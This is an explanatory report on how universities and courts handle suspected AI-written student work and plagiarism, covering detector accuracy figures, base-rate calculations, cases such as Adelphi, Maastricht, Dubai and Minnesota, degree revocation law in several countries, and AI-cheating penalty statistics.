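- ChatGPT was not a prohibited aid, because the university's general rules often allowed all aids in take-home exams and the course plan set no limits.
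- The student had not passed off the quotations as their own writing, because a quotation plainly comes from someone else.
- The quotations were false, but the student said they had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, like Google. The court did not find this unreasonable, and nothing else showed a knowing attempt to mislead.

The remaining explanation was carelessness. The student should have checked the quotations. The three false ones made the exam worse, and the faculty could take that into account when grading it. The university appealed, arguing that anyone who uses ChatGPT has a duty to learn how it works and that the student had been at least indifferent to whether the exam was done properly. The administrative court of appeal adopted the lower court's assessment.

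The university's argument resembles the recklessness standard in the American definition of research misconduct, and it would be stronger now because the problem is better known. The court also relied on the university's lack of clear guidance, and many universities have since written some. The Rotterdam student's bibliographies were about as fictitious as these quotations, but her programme had told her exactly what to declare.

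### Questioning the author

Oral questioning is the obvious test when a student denies using AI. On 6 March 2026, the Maastricht appeals board ruled on a constitutional law paper that Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays, had scored at 100%. The board held that such a report, even at 100%, cannot be decisive on its own and has to fit with other concrete and verifiable circumstances.

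The faculty found its evidence mainly in conversations with the student. Tutors reported that her written English was far better than her spoken English. She could describe her topic in general terms but could not adequately explain key concepts or the central reasoning. The faculty also considered the paper's structure mechanical and generic.

The student answered most of this by saying that she was under stress, that the conversation took place more than a month after the assignment, and that a writer has time to find the right phrase and look words up in a dictionary. The board accepted that the delay could explain why she did not remember exact wording, but not why she could not explain her own main concepts. It upheld the finding and the penalty, so she lost all her results for the course and the resit.

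The distinction between wording and concepts is sensible. Comparing spoken and written English gives much weaker evidence, because the two normally differ when someone works in a second language. Questioning tests understanding, which is only loosely related to authorship. A student who has a chatbot write the essay and then studies it carefully for an hour will do well, while an anxious student who wrote every word may not. A bad interview can still justify a low mark, whatever caused it.

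### How accurate detectors are now

A detector gives each text a score and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly label human work as AI-generated (a false positive) or fail to label AI-generated text (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages from four language models. The commercial detectors did very well, but the free one, an older model called RoBERTa, labelled 95% of the human passages as AI at the middle threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI later tested the versions of the same three commercial detectors available in June 2026, using 495 human passages and text from newer models. For half of the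 AI passages, it gave the model a prompt of a few words. For the other half, it showed the model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style.

| Detector | Human text flagged, Jabarian and Imas | Human text flagged, Epoch AI | AI text missed, plain prompt | AI text missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
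| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

The last two columns are from Epoch AI, and the first uses the middle threshold. These results are much better than the reputation detectors had in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own for inaccuracy. But a detector that does well on one collection of texts may do worse on another. Originality.ai's false positives rose from about one in a thousand to one in 26, and 16 of the 19 passages it wrongly flagged were fiction. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which could mean 60 false accusations at a university with 10,000 honest theses.

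Style imitation matters for universities because students already have five old essays to show the model as samples. Imitation evaded detection most often in scientific writing, where the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of such passages. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini had written in a borrowed style.

Editing can also hide AI text. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, one of several "humanizer" programs that rewrite text to get past detectors. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. But Murdock and Tadinada, in a 2025 study cited by Steptoe, concluded that detectors cannot reliably identify text that AI has rewritten. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested what is probably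 the most common case, a student who reworks a chatbot's draft by hand.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time consistently misclassified writing by non-native speakers of English as AI-generated. Those detectors are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the current versions of Pangram or GPTZero. The newer studies do not settle the matter either. Jabarian and Imas used novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and Epoch AI used work by well-known writers. Neither study included student essays or reported results by first language. A university that relies on these figures when it accuses a foreign student is assuming that they apply to that student's writing.

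Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution choose the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate, then adjust the detector to stay below it. They suggest a strict limit for education. This would also make the detector unlikely to flag a student who only used software to correct grammar, but the detector would miss more of the students who did submit AI-generated work.

### What a flag is worth

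Even with an accurate detector, a large share of accusations can be false if few students use AI. In a hypothetical example, a university runs 10,000 theses through a detector that catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 1% of non-users.

| | If 20% used AI | If 2% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 200 |
| Users flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Non-users | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Non-users flagged | 80 | 98 |
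| All flagged | 1,880 | 278 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | about 4% | about 35% |

Both columns describe the same detector. If *p* is the share of students who used AI, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged students who are innocent is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. Cutting *f* to 0.1% lowers that share from 35% to about 5%, so when a university buys a detector, the false-positive rate deserves far more attention than the detection rate.

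In the second column, a flag is right about 65% of the time. A university whose standard is "more likely than not" could therefore punish all 278 flagged students on the score alone, 98 of them wrongly. It could not do so if the standard were "beyond reasonable doubt". In the first column, one in every 24 flagged students is innocent, which may or may not amount to a reasonable doubt. In practice nobody knows *p*, which differs between courses and kinds of assignment.

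The percentage on a Turnitin report is the share of the text that the software classifies as AI-written. The Maastricht board misread the 100% as the probability that AI had written the text, as many people do. A score of 100% means only that the software flagged the whole text, which it can do by mistake.

### The Adelphi case

In a case reported by Newsday, a first-year student at Adelphi University, near New York City, got such a score in November 2024 for a history paper on Christianity and Islam. The student, who has learning and neurological disabilities, had written the paper with a tutor from the university's paid support programme. His professor gave it a zero, partly because he thought AI had written it, and reported him. The professor cited the Turnitin score and wrote that the paper lacked the voice he associated with this student "or any college student". He also stated that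 the student had acknowledged using Grammarly, a writing program with AI features, but the student stated that he had said his grammatical help came from a tutor.

The student ran the paper through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer found against him anyway, and the same officer rejected his appeal. The student only had to attend a workshop on plagiarism, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. His family spent a six-figure sum on a lawsuit.

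On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled for the student. She called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to expunge his record. The officer had failed to consider the two contrary detector results, and by deciding the appeal himself he had denied the student the meaningful appeal that the university's policies promised. Adelphi had defended Turnitin in court as reliable and accurate, and said the professor had also drawn on ten years of grading. After the ruling, it said it was evaluating the decision.

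The two favourable scores would not have proved much by themselves. Detectors miss AI text more often than they flag human text, at least in the tests above, and a student can try several programs and submit only the results that help. But the university could not treat one detector's output as strong evidence and ignore two others without giving a reason.

American courts mostly examine whether a university treated the student fairly, and a university can win without an AI detector. Steptoe contrasts Adelphi with a case at the University of Minnesota, which expelled a doctoral student over an exam. The university's evidence was that his answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. This is weaker evidence than a missing source, since people can change their style and read beyond the syllabus. A federal court nevertheless dismissed his complaint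 in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice of the allegations, had an advocate, and had been able to present evidence and appeal.

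## How universities revoke degrees for plagiarism

A university that finds copied passages before graduation can fail the student, but after graduation it has to undo its own decision, often years later. Plagiarism Today's *Revoking Degrees* (2018) describes a Canadian case involving a master's degree that the University of Calgary awarded in 2003. About ten years later, the graduate was teaching at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, which obtained a copy of his thesis, ran it through plagiarism-detection software and reported the result to Calgary. Calgary did its own investigation, let him defend his work before three tribunals, and rescinded the degree. He sued, arguing that the tribunals had no jurisdiction and had treated him unfairly.

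In 2018 a judge in Alberta ruled for the university. The process had not been perfect, but the judge considered it fair enough given how serious the allegations were. It counted against the graduate that Calgary had warned him about plagiarism in 2002, before he defended the thesis, and that he had admitted to plagiarism in the draft. (The warning is also a little awkward for Calgary, which knew about the problem and still passed the thesis.)

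### From complaint to decision

Many of the best-documented revocations concern invented data, not plagiarism, but the procedure is much the same. The 2023 judgment of the Supreme Court of Texas sets out the whole sequence for K.E., a biologist who received her doctorate from Texas State University in 2011:

1. Her former adviser, who was writing an article with her, noticed inconsistencies in the thesis data and reported them to the university.
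2. A committee of three met K.E., her lawyer and her forensic expert, and recommended a full investigation. She replied to its report in writing.
3. The university charged her formally and told her what procedure it would follow and how she could appeal.
4. An investigating committee of three held a two-day hearing, at which she had a lawyer, called witnesses and cross-examined others. It found that she had falsified and fabricated data, and recommended revocation.
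5. The university's president rejected her appeal and passed the recommendation to the Board of Regents, the governing body of the university system.
6. The Regents heard her objections in a closed session and revoked the degree.

The main evidence at a plagiarism hearing is a comparison of texts. Someone sets passages from the thesis beside the suspected sources and notes how closely they match, whether the thesis credits the source anywhere, and what each passage contributes to the argument. Software can match passages with the same wording, but it has more trouble with translations, so finding those takes someone who has read the originals. *Revocation of academic degrees based on real-life examples*, a collection of cases from the European Network for Academic Integrity, includes that of Pál Schmitt, then president of Hungary. According to the allegations, about 180 pages of his doctoral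 thesis were a translation of a Bulgarian scholar's work and another 16 came from a German author.

Judging the matches requires knowledge of the field's customs. At Wageningen University in the Netherlands, two integrity committees ruled against a graduate over a thesis on climate and conflict in colonial Africa and Asia. The university's objections committee then pointed out that no independent specialist had looked at the thesis, so the university asked two professors to do so. One reported that the graduate had changed the meaning of two archival quotations by altering words and leaving out passages without marking the gaps, and had assembled a third from separate fragments. The other thought the altered quotations fitted the thesis's hypothesis better than the originals did. An expert on the graduate's side checked about 40 quotations, found nearly all of them accurate, and could not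 trace three. These findings do not flatly contradict each other, because a thesis can quote accurately in most places and still misquote at the points that matter most.

The people who establish the facts usually cannot revoke the degree. In Texas the Regents made that decision, and at Wageningen the doctorate board did. Denmark's national misconduct board can find plagiarism in a doctoral thesis but cannot revoke the degree. This division gives the graduate another chance to object but slows the process. Wageningen received its complaint in March 2018 and revoked the doctorate fourteen months later, and the litigation lasted until December 2024.

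### Where the power comes from

American statutes rarely mention revocation, so judges have had to infer that universities have the power. In 1978 and 1982, Kent State University in Ohio discovered that two of its graduates, from 1966 and 1967, had never completed the requirements for their bachelor's degrees. It invited them to a hearing, but they did not attend and sued before it could act. The trial court held that the university could not revoke a degree some 15 years old. The Ohio Supreme Court disagreed in *Waliga v. Board of Trustees of Kent State University* (1986), holding that a university may revoke a degree if it shows good cause, "such as fraud, deceit, or error", and gives the graduate a fair hearing. The court reasoned that a university would otherwise have to keep certifying an achievement it knew to be false.

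The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed this reasoning in *Wilson W. Crook, III v. Deane Baker* (1987). Crook had received a master's degree in geology from the University of Michigan in 1977 for a thesis on a supposedly new mineral he called "texasite". His professors later doubted that he had done the measurements, which would have taken at least 200 hours on the university's microprobe. The log recorded far less time. They invited him back to rerun his data, monitored the computer without his knowledge, and found that he was typing in the results he wanted it to return. Michigan revoked the degree in 1980. Crook argued that a degree is like a piece of land, which the seller cannot take back without going to court. The judges rejected the comparison because a university vouches for its graduates for as long as they hold the degree, whereas a land sale is over once it is complete.

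The Texas judges reached the same conclusion in 2023, citing decisions that applied the law of seven other states. They rejected a 1969 opinion from the state's attorney general, who had advised that only a court could annul a doctorate, even though investigators had found the dissertation to be "mainly plagiarism". The judges observed that this would require a university to sue its own graduates for cheating.

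American judges have also disagreed about an English precedent. In 1723 the Court of King's Bench ordered Cambridge to restore the degrees of Richard Bentley, a classical scholar, because the university had revoked them without giving him a hearing. The Ohio court cited the case as proof that universities have always been able to revoke degrees for good reason. The Texas dissenters thought the Ohio court had misread it, and the majority called it irrelevant. The case better supports a graduate's right to a hearing than a university's power to revoke a degree.

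These American rulings concern public universities, which must follow the Constitution, but private universities can revoke degrees too. In *Abalkhail v. Claremont University Center* (1986), which did involve a plagiarised thesis, a Californian appeals court accepted that the university had this power and judged its procedure under state common law. *Revocation of Academic Degrees by Colleges and Universities* (Reams, 1987) adds contract law as a basis for revocation. This basis fits universities that, like Texas State, announce that they grant every degree on condition of honest work.

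Dutch law also does not mention revocation. A district court upheld Wageningen's decision to revoke a doctorate in April 2023, and the Council of State (2024) settled the dispute. A university's power to award doctorates includes the power to withdraw one it should not have awarded, unless the nature of the decision or the statute rules this out. Szuhai and Helstone (2025), in *Schenden wetenschappelijke integriteit leidt tot rechtsgeldig intrekken doctorsgraad*, note that the court had never ruled on the revocation of a doctorate before.

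Germany's sixteen states are responsible for education, so universities revoke doctorates under their state's higher education and administrative procedure laws and the doctoral regulations of the university or faculty. The best-known case began in February 2011, when a law professor reviewing the published thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the defence minister, found passages copied from newspapers. Guttenberg said he had not knowingly or intentionally deceived anyone, and asked the University of Bayreuth to withdraw his doctorate. Bayreuth did so within days, under Bavaria's general rules on withdrawing unlawful decisions, without deciding whether he had meant to deceive. A university commission concluded in May that he had.

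Annette Schavan, Germany's federal education minister, denied plagiarizing her 1980 doctoral thesis, so the University of Düsseldorf had to decide whether she had deliberately deceived it. Its faculty council found that she had and revoked her doctorate in February 2013. Schavan sued, but the administrative court in Düsseldorf upheld the revocation in March 2014, and she did not appeal.

Article 37 of China's Degree Law, in force since January 2025, allows a university to refuse or revoke a degree if it finds ghostwriting, plagiarism, fabrication or similar misconduct in the thesis. A draft that legislators published in 2023 also named writing by artificial intelligence, but the final text does not. A university that wants to act against a machine-written thesis therefore has to treat it as ghostwriting or as other "academic misconduct", which the word "similar" allows. The Beijing Institute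 of Technology (2024) copied the three named offences into its own rules without adding AI. Its degree committee decides by secret ballot. If the graduate objects, a review panel at least half the size of that committee must consider the case and hear the graduate in person or in writing.

Not every country lets universities revoke degrees. When critics accused Slovakia's prime minister of plagiarism in 2020, the country had no clear legislation for revoking degrees, so nobody investigated further. In the Czech Republic, Palacký University tried to revoke a 2015 master's degree because it believed the student had worn an earpiece in her final state exam. A court ruled for the graduate in 2019, reasoning that the examiners should have caught any cheating at the time and referred it to the disciplinary committee. Judges in Texas saw no difference between catching a cheat before and after graduation,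 so they would presumably have ruled for the university.

### Notice and a hearing

Judges care a great deal whether the graduate knew the accusation and could answer it. The other graduate in the Texas litigation, S.O., a chemist, says the committee that first recommended revoking her doctorate gave her no notice, no documents and no chance to speak. She sued in 2014, and the University of Texas restored the degree while the two sides discussed a fuller procedure. In its next notice, the university specified the compounds whose data she had allegedly misreported, named the possible witnesses, listed the documents, and told her she could challenge the panel's members, cross-examine witnesses and appeal. The hearing never took place, so the allegation against her remained unproven when the Supreme Court ruled in 2023.

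A university can revoke a degree after a hearing that is less formal than a trial. Michigan gave Crook more than five months between the first charges and the hearing, which lasted eight hours. His lawyer could advise him and make an opening statement but could not question witnesses. A district judge called the hearing a "circus-like free-for-all" and ordered the university to restore the degree. The Sixth Circuit considered the hearing informal but adequate and reversed her decision. The judges reasoned that Crook was educated and knew the subject in dispute, so he could question witnesses himself. That reasoning is plausible when a geologist is arguing about a microprobe, but less so when someone has to defend a career in front of former teachers.

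In January 2015, Peking University revoked the doctorate of Yu Yanru, a historian, because of plagiarism in a journal article. Two Beijing courts annulled the decision in 2017. The university had spoken to Yu about the article, but it had not told her that it was considering revocation, let her argue against it, or cited a specific legal provision. The courts did not clear her of plagiarism. China's Degree Law now requires a university to tell the graduate what it intends to do and why, and to hear the response before deciding.

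Wageningen made a similar mistake. It should have heard the graduate again after the two professors reported, because their evidence was new. The Council of State excused the flaw because the graduate had had more than four years, and several court proceedings, to answer the reports, and nothing he said had changed the outcome. Unlike Yu, he had known since 2018 what he was accused of. The university still had to pay his legal costs for the appeal.

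American lawyers sometimes base the right to a hearing on the idea that a degree is property. UAH's *A Matter of Degree*, guidance from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, says it is clear from the cases that graduates of public universities have this property interest. The Crook judgment is weaker support than that suggests, because Michigan did not dispute the point and the judges only assumed it. The Council of State rejected the idea under European human rights law. It did not think a doctorate had an economic value of its own, even though one may be required for many academic jobs and may lead to a higher salary. The graduate was still entitled to a careful procedure, so whether a degree counts as property may matter less than the American lawyers' argument suggests.

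### Proof, deception and proportionality

The standard of proof for revoking a degree varies. Texas State had to show only that misconduct was more likely than not, a standard K.E. challenged as too low. Michigan's committee required "clear and convincing" evidence. In the Wageningen case, the district court asked in 2023 whether the university had shown that manipulation was "sufficiently plausible", in Retraction Watch's translation, whereas the Council of State concluded that the breach was beyond reasonable doubt.

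The standard of proof a university uses probably matters less in a plagiarism case than in one about AI use, since anyone can inspect the matching passages. The arguments are about whether the author intended to deceive and whether the examiners would have passed the thesis without those passages.

The Council of State ruled that the thesis did not prove its author could do research independently, as Dutch law requires, because nobody could trace parts of its data to a source. The university would not have awarded the degree had it known this. The graduate submitted a new statistical analysis in which his conclusions still held without the disputed data. The court rejected this argument because the analysis showed that his conclusions might be right, but not that he had reached them honestly. It added that he could have answered the criticism by showing where the disputed figures and quotations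 appeared in the archives, but had not done so in over five years.

The same reasoning would apply to a thesis that a friend or a language model wrote, even if every sentence were correct. It is harder to apply to a few copied paragraphs in a background chapter, because the research itself may well be the author's own. The Danish board is also more lenient about this kind of copying.

The role of intent varies by jurisdiction. *Waliga* allows revocation for error alone, without deception. In the Dutch case, the national integrity board said that a breach did not depend on whether the graduate had meant to mislead. The Council of State considered whether he could have relied on keeping the degree, and found that he could not because he knew or could reasonably have known that his methods were improper. He had taken courses on research integrity, and every researcher knows not to invent figures.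 He blamed his supervisors for never objecting. The court said that they perhaps should have, but did not accept this as an excuse.

He also argued that revocation was disproportionate, and that the university could have attached a correction to the thesis instead. He cited poor supervision, the length of the procedure, the time that had passed, a breach of confidentiality and his lack of intent. The court gave more weight to public trust in science, and thought a correction would not restore it. Public trust is at stake in every case of misconduct and one person's circumstances will rarely outweigh it, so in practice the outcome depends mostly on the nature and gravity of the breach.

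Wageningen's integrity committee had found a "serious" violation, but the national board told the university to delete the adjective because the code of conduct then in force did not grade violations. Wageningen University (2024) nevertheless used the word again when it announced that it had won the case. PNN, the Dutch network of PhD candidates, welcomed the ruling but insisted that universities must reserve revocation for "serious violations" and never use it for honest mistakes. The ruling gives candidates who make such mistakes some protection, because it was based on what the graduate knew or should have known, but it sets no threshold for how much misconduct justifies revocation.

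### Whether time runs out

None of the leading rulings sets a deadline. The gap between award and revocation has ranged from two years to more than three decades:

| Graduate | University | Awarded | Revoked | Gap | How the problem surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annette Schavan (plagiarism) | Düsseldorf | 1980 | 2013 | 33 years | Anonymous critics compared texts online |
| Pál Schmitt (plagiarism) | University of Physical Education, Budapest | 1992 | 2012 | 20 years | Press reports |
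| John Walsh (plagiarism) | US Army War College | 2007 | 2014 | 7 years | *The New York Times* |
| Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg (plagiarism) | Bayreuth | 2007 | 2011 | 4 years | A professor's review of the published thesis |
| Wilson Crook (invented data) | Michigan | 1977 | 1980 | 3 years | An allegation about his later work |
| Unnamed historian (manipulated data) | Wageningen | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years | A colleague saw conflicting results at a conference |

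Under German administrative law, an authority normally has one year from the day it learns the facts to withdraw a favourable decision. This limit does not apply if the person obtained the decision by deception, so a graduate who deceived the examiners can never be sure that the degree is safe from revocation.

The case for a deadline for revoking degrees is that citation customs change, supervisors die, and a person may have built thirty years of honest work on a degree. Schavan's doctorate was her only university degree, so losing it left her with none. The usual argument against a deadline is that the university repeats the false certification every day. Plagiarism is also unusually easy to prove after a long delay, because the thesis and its sources are still in the library, whereas Crook's original measurements had disappeared within two years. A student's conversations with a chatbot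 may not last much longer, so a university that discovers suspicious prose in a thesis thirty years from now will have far less evidence than Düsseldorf had.

### The thesis, the diploma and the job

After the Regents revoked K.E.'s degree, Texas State marked the revocation on her transcript. The president asked her to return the diploma and stop saying she held a doctorate from the university. K.E. then pursued a claim that the procedure had been unfair, arguing among other things that two of the three members of the investigating committee were not impartial or did not appear to be. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. If she won, a judge could order the university to restore the degree and clear her record until it held a new hearing.

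Wageningen retracted the thesis and said it would ask journals to retract the articles based on it. The journals decide for themselves whether to do so, and one of the articles had already received a long correction in 2018. Wageningen also promised to repay the bonus that the Dutch ministry pays universities for each doctorate.

No court in these cases dismissed anyone from a job. Wageningen informed the graduate's employer of its findings in 2019 and let the employer decide what to do. Where the law or an employer requires a doctorate for a post, losing the degree removes the qualification, but dismissal is a separate decision. *Revocation of academic degrees based on real-life examples* lists a press report that Victor Ponta, a former prime minister of Romania, faced possible exclusion from the Bucharest bar after he lost his doctorate. Politicians do not need a doctorate to hold office,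 yet Guttenberg, Schavan and Schmitt all resigned. Carmen Montón, Spain's health minister, resigned in 2018 over alleged plagiarism in her master's dissertation, although she denied it and kept the degree.

### How common revocation is, and who gets caught

Nobody can say reliably how often universities revoke degrees. Plagiarism Today wrote in 2018 that there were "few, if any, statistics" and concluded from the cases it knew that revocation is rare. In 2014, Stanford's business school revoked the degree of a convicted insider trader because he had falsified his grades when he applied. Observers believed the school had never revoked a degree before.

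Court judgments undercount revocations because a revocation that the graduate doesn't challenge in court produces no judgment. Michigan told the Sixth Circuit that it and many other universities had rescinded degrees, and the judges remarked that these cases had apparently produced no reported decisions. In a 1987 opinion, the Texas attorney general responded to two university systems and Texas Tech University, which had asked whether they had to disclose the names of people whose degrees they had rescinded since 1977. Evidently there were some, but the Texas judgment that mentions the opinion gives no number. Wageningen's rector said in 2023 that no one had previously gone to court to challenge a Dutch university's power to revoke degrees, but Dutch universities may have revoked degrees without facing a court challenge.

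Germany has the largest public record of suspect theses. VroniPlag Wiki, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has published side-by-side comparisons documenting plagiarism in roughly 200 theses. This total does not measure revocations, since each university decides what to do with the evidence. It also does not measure how common plagiarism is in German theses, because the volunteers choose which ones to examine. Estimating a rate would require checking a random sample of theses from a given year and tracking what the universities did about the plagiarized ones.

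The known cases are heavily skewed towards people in public life. Ten of the 15 people in the European network's collection were politicians. The collection exists to illustrate the problem, so its compilers may have preferred famous names, but a better explanation is that people generally stop reading a thesis once its author has graduated. Critics return to it when the author becomes a minister, and an employer may do so when the author applies for a job or a promotion. Recent graduates are also more exposed than earlier ones, because a thesis that anyone can download is much easier to check than a typescript in one library.

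This selection is unfair in one sense, because a famous person can be more likely to lose a degree than an unknown person who copied the same number of pages. The finding against the famous person can still be correct. The selection also means that universities often have to judge plagiarism while newspapers and political opponents are demanding a result, which is another reason to insist on a proper hearing.

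### Jason Arday's doctorate

A British case from 2026 shows that public attention can move much faster than the awarding university. Jason Arday, a sociologist at the University of Cambridge, received his doctorate from Liverpool John Moores University in 2015. According to *Jason Arday* (Ahmed, 2026), intense press coverage of allegations that he had plagiarised parts of the thesis led Cambridge to announce an investigation into his appointment and his work. Arday resigned in August and died later that month, aged 41.

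Cambridge could examine its decision to hire Arday, but only Liverpool John Moores could revoke his doctorate, and it appears to have left the degree in place. The journalist Benjamin Ryan (2026), a critic of Arday's scholarship, says the university cleared his thesis. Emerald Book's *How Jason Arday Was Repeatedly Cleared of Plagiarism* (2026), which defends him, reports that several institutional investigations, two publishers' reviews and a university panel attributed the overlaps in his work to honest error. Emerald Book is not a neutral source, but Ryan agrees that the thesis was cleared. Cambridge had announced its investigation only shortly before Arday resigned, so the allegations ended his career there without a finding of plagiarism from Cambridge or, as far as these accounts show, from Liverpool John Moores.

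## What universities have done in cases involving language models

Universities have punished thousands of students for using language models without permission. The evidence on graduates and staff comes from individual cases, most of which became known through the press.

### How many students

The best-known British figures come from The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025). The newspaper used the Freedom of Information Act to ask 155 universities how many cases of misconduct they had proved over five years, and 131 sent at least some data. Those universities proved almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023-24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Using figures up to May 2025, the newspaper projected about 7.5 per 1,000 for 2024-25.

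The 7,000 cases, at a rate of 5.1 per 1,000 students, correspond to a student population of about 1.4 million, or roughly half of all students at British universities. More than 27% of the universities that replied did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category in 2023-24. As they start to do so, the recorded rate will rise even if students behave as before.

The number of proven cases is also a poor guide to how many students cheat. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated work to their own university's assessments, and 94% of it went undetected. In a Higher Education Policy Institute survey, 88% of students said they had used AI for assessments, although that would include uses their universities allow.

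Swedish universities suspended or warned 851 students over AI tools in 2025, up from 237 in 2024, according to official figures in The Local's *Number of AI cheats more than treble at Swedish universities* (2026). Students disciplined for ordinary plagiarism fell from 1,338 to 755. The combined total rose only 2%, from 1,575 to 1,606, so AI seems largely to have replaced copying, at least in the cheating that teachers catch. Britain shows a similar shift. The Guardian found 15.2 proven cases of plagiarism per 1,000 students in 2023-24 and expected about 8.5 the following year.

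A count can also jump because an institution changes its procedures. At Williams College in Massachusetts, AI accounted for 26 of 55 honour code cases in a single autumn term, after only 4 of 25 in each of the two previous academic years. But the college had just overhauled the committee that hears them, and The Williams Record's *Honor Code violations increase sharply following changes to Committee on Academic Integrity* reports that the faculty may now trust the process more. Lecturers who trust a committee are more likely to send it cases. At Princeton, 10 of the 42 academic infractions reported in 2023-24 involved AI, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*

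### The spread of student penalties

The Guardian published no breakdown of penalties. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) found that they ranged from written warnings and lower grades to the failure of entire modules, which shows the range but not how often universities used each one. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* is more useful because it lists the penalty in every proven case it covers:

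| Penalty | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal reprimand | 0 | 1 |
| Zero for the assessment, with a resubmission capped at the pass mark | 0 | 2 |
| Zero for the module, with a resubmission capped at the pass mark | 1 | 0 |
| Zero for the module, with a resubmission that earns credit but no marks | 1 | 5 |
| Zero for the whole academic year, with capped retakes | 0 | 3 |
| Zero for the module, no retake and no award (expulsion) | 0 | 1 |
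| **Proven cases** | **2** | **12** |

In 2024/25, nine of the 12 students lost at least a whole module, and one had to leave. These penalties are heavy, but the table probably leaves out most minor cases. Imperial has more than 20,000 students, so at the national rate it would have had over 100 proven cases a year. The college also sent one of the four allegations from 2023/24 back to a department for "summary processing" and lists no penalty for it. The table is therefore better evidence of what happens to students whose cases reach the central procedure than of what typically happens when a lecturer suspects a student of using a chatbot.

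Swedish universities usually suspend students they discipline for cheating with AI. Universitetsläraren's *AI cheating among students more than doubled* surveyed 35 institutions and counted 770 suspensions and 75 warnings over AI from the beginning of 2023 until the survey in 2025, so 91% of these penalties were suspensions. The first Swedish student disciplined for using ChatGPT, who admitted it at Uppsala University in February 2023, got a warning.

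This does not make Sweden especially harsh. The country's Higher Education Ordinance lets a disciplinary board suspend a student for up to six months, after which the student can return, and lets the vice-chancellor issue a warning in other cases. A British university can instead deduct marks or cap a resubmission, so a case that loses a British student ten marks may lead to a suspension in Sweden or to no disciplinary measure.

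Practice differs between Swedish universities as well. Warnings made up 24% of the penalties at Stockholm University (24 warnings and 77 suspensions) and 16% at Linköping (12 and 63), but only about 6% at the other institutions combined. Stockholm's lecturers may report more of the minor cases they notice, since the university has made a point of teaching them about AI, or its vice-chancellor may be more lenient.

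### An expulsion in Dubai

Expulsion is rare in these figures, but two students have challenged theirs in court. One, in Dubai, had completed everything except the thesis for a master's degree in international dispute resolution law. On 7 December 2023, the university's academic integrity officer emailed him to say that the thesis did not appear to be his own work. Two months later, an investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that he had generated parts of it with AI and copied other material without proper acknowledgement. The university's conduct committee dismissed him from the programme, and his internal appeal failed.

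He sued to be reinstated, finish the thesis and receive the degree, and sought 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000) in compensation. He lost in the Court of First Instance in February 2025, the Court of Appeal in July 2026 and the Court of Cassation on 29 October 2026, nearly three years after the first email (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*).

The law student mainly argued that AI detectors are unreliable and can't prove misconduct. The Court of Cassation held that doubts about detectors did not undermine the other evidence. An expert appointed by the Court of Appeal had found inaccurate or invented legal references in the thesis, and judicial rulings that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly. The student objected that the court had not asked the expert to examine the thesis's content, but the judges considered the content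 relevant to the integrity of the work.

According to Ali, the investigator's report of 2024 concerned AI-generated text and unacknowledged copying. If the invented rulings first came up in court, the university dismissed the student on one set of grounds and kept him out partly on another, which he had no chance to answer before the committee. A Dutch court would probably have questioned that more closely. The student also argued that dismissal was excessive and a lesser penalty would have been enough, but the court let the dismissal stand.

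### The Minnesota expulsion

The second student was in the third year of a doctorate in health economics at the University of Minnesota and already had a doctorate in economics from another university. In August 2024 he took a preliminary exam remotely while travelling in Morocco. The exam allowed course materials but prohibited AI. The four graders suspected he had used it anyway. One of them put the questions to an AI program and found its answers similar to his.

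In a 35-page response, the student denied using AI. The university then offered him a choice between expulsion, which it called an "informal resolution", and a formal hearing. He chose the hearing because he could hardly do worse there. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel unanimously found it more likely than not that he had used AI. The panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work, the irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work, his "repeated excuses" and inconsistencies in his testimony. It said it did not rely on detectors.

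Some of this evidence is weak. Irrelevant sources are a familiar sign of chatbot writing, but nobody seems to have tested whether these four graders could tell AI text from a student's own work. An innocent student also offers explanations, and a panel that disbelieves him may well call them excuses. The panel chose expulsion because it thought his conduct had irreparably destroyed the trust between a doctoral student and his professors. That reasoning is hardest on a student who denies the charge, because he can't show remorse without confessing.

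The student lost his student visa because of the expulsion and has called the case a "conspiracy" by his professors, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. He sued one professor in December 2024 and several university employees in federal court the next month. He later filed two more court cases against the university and a national-origin discrimination complaint with the state's human rights department.

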